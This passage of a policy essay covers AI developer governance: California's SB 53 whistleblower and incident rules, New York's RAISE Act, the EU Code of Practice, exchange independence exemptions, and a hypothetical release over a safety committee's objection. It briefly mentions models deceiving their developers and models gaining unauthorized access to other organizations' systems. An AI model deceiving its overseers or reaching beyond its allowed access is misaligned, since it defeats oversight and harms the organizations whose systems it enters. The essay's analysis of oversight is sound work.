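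A quarterly summary would have helped only a little in the summer of 2026. About six weeks passed between the first warning at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face, so the summary could easily have arrived too late. And because it would go to the directors of the company that develops the models, Kolter would see it only through his right to their information.

California's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing this group. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an assistant who takes the safety committee's minutes may not, even though the assistant is more likely to know that management overruled the committee.

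#### What the incident rules missed

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger the law's disclosure rules. As enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

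In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for behavior that could give them unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. OpenAI had once opposed the law, and the request served its interests after the embarrassing incident, but it did address a real gap in the law.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. One sets criteria for independent verification organizations. The other creates a state registry by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors can assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Such an auditor could compare the committee's written decisions with the launch dates. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade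 group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely resembles SB 53. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but it lacks an equivalent of California's anonymous channel to directors.

The EU Code of Practice goes furthest in addressing board governance. Developers can use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable models since August 2, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

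Signatories to the code must decide who oversees systemic risk (broadly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), who manages it, who monitors that work and who checks that the whole system works. Under the code, a large company is presumed to have done this properly if, among other things, it gives oversight to a specific committee of its supervisory board or to a suitable independent body. The executive who monitors risk management should not also run research or product development. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

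A company can meet the code's conditions with a committee of directors who have never disagreed with the chief executive. The code applies the word "independent" only to the alternative to a board committee, and it does not require a board committee to have a veto. The code's requirement for resources does address a weakness that critics have identified at the OpenAI Foundation. Meta, too, must comply with the AI Act, but it can propose its own way to do so.

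Congress had not passed a comparable national law by September 2026, when Newsom and OpenAI were both urging it to act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order could not repeal SB 53 by itself. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, was still discussing how California should implement the law. Its dozen other contributors included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee who now works for the company.

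### Stock exchanges and controlled companies

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and to have independent directors set executives' pay and choose board candidates. A company is exempt from these rules if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. It must still have an independent audit committee and tell investors that it is using the exemption.

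The exchanges wrote this exemption for companies whose dominant owner can replace the directors anyway, such as Meta and SpaceX. Oddly, a trust meant partly to make Anthropic's board more independent frees the company from the exchange's independence rules. OpenAI could probably claim the exemption too if it listed while the Foundation chose its directors.

Neither exchange requires a safety committee, so neither would punish a company for ignoring one. The exemption matters indirectly, because a company that doesn't need many independent directors may have few available to serve on a safety committee.

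### A release against the committee's objection

Suppose a developer's safety committee objects in writing to a new model on Friday, December 4, 2026, and the company releases it on Monday, December 7. The company is a listed public benefit corporation in California and has signed the EU code. It has also promised in its published framework that every major release must have the committee's approval. The table also includes a nonprofit parent and a trust, which only some developers have.

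| Who could act | How they would learn of the objection | What they could do | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent, as at OpenAI | From its own committee | Go to court over the approval right, or replace the company's directors | Within days, if most of its board agrees |
| Trustees, as at Anthropic | From a director | Replace the directors they elect | Days or weeks |
| Shareholders | From the press or board records | Sue over the balancing or oversight duty | Records: December 14 at the earliest if they have to sue for them; a ruling could take months or years |
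| Attorney general, under charity law | From a tip or a regular meeting | Subpoena documents; ask for an emergency order | Days after a tip; otherwise perhaps months |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | From a tip | Seek a fine of up to $1 million | Probably months |
| New York's attorney general, under the RAISE Act | From a tip | Nothing under this law yet | January 1, 2027, at the earliest |
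| European Commission | From the company's safety report on the model | Demand documents, require the model's withdrawal, or fine the company | Report normally due by release; action probably takes months |
| Stock exchange | From the press | Nothing | |

The December 14 date comes from Delaware's rule that a shareholder who demands records must give the company five business days to answer before going to court. California's anonymous channel could be even slower. If an employee reported the launch that Monday, the company might not have to show the report to its directors until early March.

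The Commission has the best chance of learning about the objection without a leak. Under the EU code, the company's safety report on a new model must describe how it decided to go ahead, and leaving out a formal objection would make that description misleading. SB 53 also requires a public report when a new model launches, but that report covers the model's risks and how the company assessed them, and does not have to mention a dissenting committee.

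A judge could still order the company to switch off the model if the company has not published the weights and someone has told the right official. One extra sentence in OpenAI's agreements could make that much more likely by requiring the company to notify both attorneys general before it releases a model over the committee's objection.

Enforcement also depends on how the committee's mandate is worded. If the framework had described the committee's view as advice, the company would not have broken its framework by launching, and a nonprofit parent would have no approval right to enforce. Shareholders could still sue, and the Commission could still decide that the model was too dangerous, but both would have to base their case on the model's risks rather than on a broken promise.
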